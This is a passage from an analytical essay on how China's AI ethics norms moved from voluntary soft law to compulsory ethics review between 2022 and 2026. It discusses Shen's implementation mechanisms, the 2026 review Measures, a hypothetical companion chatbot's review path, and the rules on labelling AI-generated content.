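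Shen's remaining three causes are more fundamental. The first is a paradox in which developers need large amounts of data to build systems that protect privacy, but have often intruded on privacy to get it. The second, a sociological argument he takes from Hagendorff, is that business, science and politics each follow their own goals, so ethics has little influence on any of them. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck compared ethics in modern society to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. Shen's last cause, which he considers the root of the problem, is a widespread belief that AI's advance is inevitable and that society can only adapt to it.

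If this belief is the root cause, it should weaken hard law too, because a government that thinks it must win an AI race has reason to write lenient statutes or enforce them gently. Shen's remedies deal much better with vague texts and weak incentives than with fatalism.

### Six ways to put a code into practice

Since nobody can enforce a soft rule directly, Shen proposes six indirect mechanisms. The first is organisation. Somebody has to keep a code up to date, recruit signatories and check what they do. Governments may neglect the checking because they want the industry to grow, and companies may care mainly about their image. In Shen's account, Google dismissed Gebru in 2020 over a paper that criticised large language models, and several senior members of its ethics team then left. He puts more trust in independent watchdogs and research teams, but they need institutions that leave them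 room to work.

Pressure can come from public opinion, protest or supervision. Bad publicity hurts a company only if the media can report openly, customers care about ethics and a competitor offers something better. Protest requires that employees and outsiders have some freedom to object. In 2019, for example, thousands of Google employees objected to members of a new AI ethics council, and the company dissolved it little more than a week after creating it. All of Shen's examples of protest are American, and protest may work less well in China. The carmakers' pledge suggests that public criticism can work there too, at least when a statute supports the critics.

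To reward compliance, independent bodies can certify or rank companies, funders and journals can make it a condition of funding or publication, and regulators can supervise responsible companies less closely. Shen regards government purchasing that insists on ethical products as the most direct incentive, because it provides companies with income, while a certificate improves their reputation. Certification works only if the certifier is independent. Lighter supervision is an incentive only if ordinary supervision is strict, so it depends on hard law.

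Technical methods help engineers turn a value into steps in their work. Examples include Gebru's datasheets and ECCOLA, a Finnish-led team's modular method for building ethical questions into agile development, in which programmers work in short cycles. Such methods need to fit the way developers already work, and managers have to allow time for them.

Benchmarks make a broad principle specific to one kind of product. A robot that helps someone bathe raises different concerns from one that monitors a patient, so each needs its own version of a privacy rule. Writing a benchmark requires the product to have a fairly settled use. This is harder with general-purpose models because, as Zeng and colleagues observe, nobody can list all their applications in advance.

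The sixth mechanism, interaction with hard law, needs a statute and an authority willing to use it. Shen takes an American example from Marchant. If a company publicly commits itself to a code and then breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission can treat this as an unfair or deceptive practice. The code remains voluntary, but the promise to follow it has legal consequences, so a cautious company might promise less.

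Shen's other example of hardening, the process by which soft law gains binding force, is mistaken. He writes that California has put the Asilomar AI Principles into state legislation. These are 23 principles that researchers and others drew up in 2017 at a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. But in 2018 California adopted only a concurrent resolution, ACR 215, which CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) summarises as expressing the legislature's support for the principles as guiding values.

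The institute celebrated the vote, but acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The misreading may come from Marchant, who wrote that California had adopted legislation "expressing support" for the principles and suggested that they might already have begun to harden into law. Five years later, that process had not got much further. In its analysis *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a nearly identical resolution, also a soft-law measure, to express continued support, and noted that the principles are not legally binding.

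### How much came from Luo and Song

Shen praises the 2009 book as a landmark of Chinese soft-law scholarship. He takes from it the problem of turning validity into effectiveness, and three of its six grounds of obedience: incentives, social pressure and organisational pressure. He finds the book thin on practice, so he draws on foreign research for evidence of how soft law takes effect. The German political scientist Miriam Hartlapp, for instance, studied European Union soft law in the member states and concluded that implementation depended on whether people gained from it, not on how legitimate the rule was. Her finding challenges Luo's emphasis on consultation, though consultation may still produce rules from which more people gain.

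Much of the treatment of AI comes from Marchant and his co-author Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez. Marchant's 2019 paper already covers certification, conditions on funding and publication, and action by the Federal Trade Commission. Shen groups such devices into general types and adds others, such as technical methods. Zeng and colleagues likewise borrow the idea of "soft law 2.0" from Marchant and Gutierrez's 2023 law-review article, *Soft Law 2.0*. The term means rules that come with their own means of implementation.

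Luo is even less visible in the article by Zeng and colleagues. They cite his work in only one of their 48 references, a 2006 volume, for the shift from one-way control to cooperation. They credit the European law scholar Linda Senden with the three functions they assign to soft law: preparing the way for state law, supplementing it, and helping to interpret it. Their main recommendation, to coordinate soft and hard law, closely resembles Luo's mixed governance, but they cite other Chinese scholars for it.

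Liu and colleagues do not cite Luo. They call ethics norms "soft measures" that are not backed by state coercion, which is very close to Luo's test for soft law, but they may have arrived at it independently. In these three articles, Luo and Song mostly influence the legal framework, while the account of how AI codes succeed or fail draws more on foreign research. Three articles are too few to generalize about the whole field.

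## From voluntary principles to required ethics review, 2022–2026

When Shen and Zeng and colleagues wrote about AI ethics norms in 2024, the Chinese state had already made part of AI ethics compulsory. The change began in March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued policy opinions on the governance of science and technology ethics. The two offices wanted ethics to come first (伦理先行), so that researchers would deal with ethical risks throughout a project. They also wanted to combine formal rules with self-restraint and to speed up law-making on ethics.

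CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. According to CSET's summary, research institutions bear the main responsibility for reviewing their own work. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the *Opinions* also require organisations that work on AI to set up ethics review committees.

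Eighteen months later, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies turned this policy into a procedure. Their trial measures for science and technology ethics review took effect on 1 December 2023 and covered every field, from animal experiments to algorithms. For seven kinds of project, a committee's approval is only preliminary and must be reviewed by outside experts. Four of the seven are biological or medical, such as growing human stem cells in animal embryos. The other three concern AI, so expert review of some AI projects has been compulsory since late 2023. The 2026 rules repeat these three categories word for word.

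This sequence fits Luo's observation that policy often comes before hard law. But Luo was thinking mainly of experiments, whereas the Party and government had already announced in 2022 that legislation would follow.

### AI ethics in the Cybersecurity Law

AI ethics norms now also appear in a statute, the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Under its new Article 20, on AI, the state "improves AI ethical norms" (translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The same sentence commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing power and strengthening security supervision.

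The clause doesn't make any ethics norm binding, places no duty on firms and carries no penalty. Jiang Ming'an would classify it, like the self-discipline clause in the recommendation-algorithm rules, as soft law, while Zeng and colleagues would classify both as hard law. It may be most useful to ministries, which can now cite a statute when they write ethics rules.

### The 2026 Measures and the 2025 draft

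In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI. Ten departments issued the final text, the trial Measures for AI ethics review and services, which is dated 20 March 2026. MIIT announced it on 3 April. The Measures took effect on the day of issue, so they had apparently been in force for two weeks before most firms could read them.

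The Measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The duty to set up an ethics committee seems to apply only to organisations whose research touches ethically sensitive areas, because it follows Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which has that limit. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an English translation, interprets the duty as applying to every company that develops AI. An organisation without a committee, or with one that can't carry out the review adequately, must send projects within the scope of the Measures to an outside service centre. Provincial authorities and ministries may set up these centres.

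The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to have committees. A firm that lacked the staff or money could have taken this to mean it was exempt. In the final version, the duty depends on how sensitive the research is.

A committee or service centre reviews six matters:

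- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks;
- fairness, including the choice of training data;
- controllability and trustworthiness, including whether users can intervene;
- transparency and explainability;
- traceable responsibility, for example through logs;
- privacy.

Five of these correspond closely to the six basic norms of 2021, which the expert committee had offered as ethical guidance. The sixth norm, on ethical literacy, reappears in a chapter on education and support. This is fairly strong evidence of hardening, because firms that could once ignore a principle of fairness now have to answer a reviewer's questions about it.

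Expert review applies to the development of three kinds of system: human–machine fusion systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions, and life and health; models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

The departments tightened the draft by giving privacy its own heading and barring a service centre from conducting both the first and second reviews of a project. But they loosened the risk assessment requirement. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the intended use, misuse and abuse of their technology, while the final text mentions only risks from its expected application. This significantly weakens the review of general-purpose models, whose developers can't foresee every use. A reviewer could still ask about misuse, but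 the final text doesn't explicitly require applicants to address it.

The Measures contain no fines of their own. Authorities investigate breaches and impose penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law and other rules. The draft had named only the Science and Technology Progress Law.

The longer list may add less than it seems to. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) for an ordinary network operator whose security failures have grave consequences, such as a large data leak. But in CSET's translation of that law, the operator's duties cover matters such as viruses, logs and backups, plus any others imposed by laws and administrative regulations, and the ethics Measures are neither a law nor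 an administrative regulation. A firm that only skipped its ethics review would therefore probably not face such a fine, though it might if its system then leaked users' conversations.

The 2023 measures still apply to anything the new ones do not cover. Their list of breaches includes forging an approval and starting a listed project without expert review. They also provide for civil liability where a breach causes damage, and criminal liability where it amounts to a crime.

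### A companion chatbot under review

If a private firm is developing a chatbot that acts as a devoted friend, and test users grow strongly attached to it, the project very likely falls on the expert-review list. Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (段志超, 王雨婷, 2026) take this view of human-like AI in general in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, and name companion robots as a likely example of the first type on the list.

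A chatbot that exists only on a phone is less clearly covered, because the Measures don't define "human–machine fusion" (人机融合), which could mean a closer physical connection, such as an implanted or wearable device. The English translations also differ on whether emotions are joined to life and health by "and" (Geopolitechs) or "or" (CSET). If both effects are required, a chatbot that changes people's moods without affecting their health might not need review, though a cautious firm would apply anyway.

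The firm might still avoid expert review, though not the first review. The authorities can waive expert review for AI services that already need registration, filing or approval, if that process includes ethical compliance. Since 15 July 2026, interim measures on human-like AI services have required providers of companion chatbots to file their algorithms, assess safety and maintain an ethics review system. Duan and colleagues think a firm that has done this could skip expert review if the filing process makes ethics a condition of approval. The timing doesn't fit well, however, because expert review concerns development and the safety assessment comes at launch.

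Without the exemption, the firm would go through the steps below. The last column applies Luo's test of state enforcement.

| Step | What happens | Soft or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The firm submits its plan, algorithms, data sources, intended users, risk assessment and emergency plan, with a signed ethics commitment. | Hard |
| First review | At least five committee members meet, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. The firm has three working days to appeal. | Hard duty to get approval, mostly soft standards |
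| Expert review | The firm applies to the provincial authority, which assembles at least five experts and sends their opinion within 30 days. | Hard |
| Decision | The committee decides on the basis of the experts' opinion. After approval, the firm has 30 days to register the project on a national platform. | Hard |
| Follow-up | The committee checks the project, normally at least every six months, and can suspend or end it. A major change in risk requires both reviews again. | Hard, with some leeway on timing |
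| Launch | The firm sends a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator. It must tell users that they are talking to AI and remind them of the time every two hours. | Hard |
| Optional measures | The firm can have its ethics management certified, follow an association's guidelines or test the chatbot in an official sandbox. | Soft |

The first review is the hardest step to classify as soft or hard law. Committee members must decide whether the chatbot serves human well-being and whether its benefits justify its risks. The ethics Measures set no limit on emotional dependence, so the members must use their own judgement, perhaps with help from an association's guidelines. Although this standard is soft, the state can punish the firm for going ahead without the committee's approval.

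The arrangement also supports Shen's point that state coercion often backs self-government. The firm appoints and pays for its own committee, but the committee's refusal has consequences outside the firm. Under the 2023 measures, a committee needs at least seven members, including someone from outside the organisation. This is a modest safeguard, since a single outsider can't easily stop a project the other members favour.

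The expert panel is a stronger check because the firm doesn't choose it. The experts examine whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of them must agree on the result. Organisations must publish their review procedures and send the state annual reports, but they don't have to publish individual decisions. Outsiders may therefore still learn little about either review, and Zeng and colleagues' complaint that nobody outside can tell what company committees do could easily remain true.

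The rules become more specific when a service launches. Providers may not make emotional dependence a goal of the service or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) for harm to people's life or health. These fines apply where other laws set no penalty. An order to shut down the service would probably be a greater threat to a large company.

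### A guideline or a regulation?

The Chinese title of the Measures uses the word 办法 ("measures"), a common name for administrative rules, and the text says that the person in charge of a covered project "shall" (应) apply for review. The official English-language press used milder terms. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the Measures a "trial guideline", and Yao (2026), in the Science and Technology Daily article *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, writes that the guideline "recommends" a review of six aspects. A foreign reader could easily conclude from this coverage that the review was voluntary.

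Even so, the document may not be entirely hard law. A full chapter encourages standards, training, research and public education without any penalty for doing nothing. The ethics Measures also have a weaker legal form than the chatbot rules, since they carry only an ordinary document number, whereas five departments issued the chatbot rules as a numbered ministerial order. Chinese law doesn't allow documents below the rank of departmental rules to create administrative penalties, which is probably why the Measures refer to penalties in existing law.

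The document is a small example of mixed governance because, by Luo's test, its required reviews are hard law and its encouragement is soft law. The required reviews have most of the practical effect. In its explanation, MIIT likewise presents penalties and support for firms as parts of the same scheme. The support is meant to address shortages of technical methods, standards and tools for ethics work.

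In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the tasks include refining provincial rules, helping to establish committees, exploring service centres and turning experience from reviews into technical standards. This partly reverses the order Luo described in Tokyo, since the compulsory procedure came first and officials are now experimenting with how to make it work.

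The programme could also produce the kind of benchmarks Shen called for. A standard for companion chatbots could list signs of dependence for reviewers to check, and their decisions would be more consistent than if they relied on general questions about well-being.

### The labelling of AI-generated content

The claim that soft law comes first can also be tested on labelling, where binding rules seem to have led. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi [解石坡, 任正奇, 周浪西], 2026) reviews the main departmental rules. Since January 2023, providers of services such as face swapping and voice synthesis have had to tell users clearly that the content is AI-generated.

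Zhihu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu introduced their labelling rules later, in response to the interim measures on generative AI of August 2023. More detailed departmental measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and make platforms check whether apps can label content properly. A mandatory national standard on labelling methods took effect at the same time.

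A binding duty therefore came first, followed by platform rules that added practical detail, and then by more detailed binding rules. Some platforms may have labelled synthetic content voluntarily before 2023, which would complicate this account. The platforms' experience may also have helped the drafters of the 2025 rules, but the dates alone can't establish that.

Soft law did come first at a more general level, since the 2018 white paper had already listed transparency as a principle. But a principle of transparency doesn't specify where a video platform should put a label or what it should write in the metadata. Luo's sequence therefore fits the history of transparency as a value better than the history of the specific labeling duty.

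### Recent scholarship and the missing AI law

Scholars writing about the new binding rules face a different problem from the one Shen and Zeng and colleagues discussed in 2024. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董慧娟, 汪彬, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, describe the chatbot rules as China's first dedicated regulation of human-like AI services, but find them imprecise. They want clearer definitions, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a risk assessment in advance. They would also consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection, since age alone can miss a vulnerable adult.

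These proposals mostly concern the quality of hard law, but they are compatible with Zeng and colleagues' aim of coordinating it with soft law. A regulation could require firms to protect vulnerable users, while a technical standard could describe the warning signs and be updated by specialists as they learned more. Dong and Wang want rules that fit the actual risks, which would probably require a similar combination of regulation and standards.

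Wei Yiming, an industry and technology expert whom Yao interviewed, said that ethics governance needs technical support as well as institutional rules. Wei wants companies and universities to develop explainable AI and tools for detecting deepfakes. Shen's six mechanisms include similar technical methods, but compulsory review gives firms a stronger reason to use them.

China has so far built this system without a general AI law, though scholars have drafted two possible versions. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) presents an unofficial model law from a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences research group that was studying AI ethics review. A second draft followed in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* summarises it as covering public and private uses of AI, with special attention to "critical AI" and penalties for violations.

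Neither proposal is an official bill. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins still listed China's AI regulations as separate rules for particular technologies, services and procedures. A general law could give ethics review its own penalties, which the ten departments could not create through the kind of document they chose to issue.
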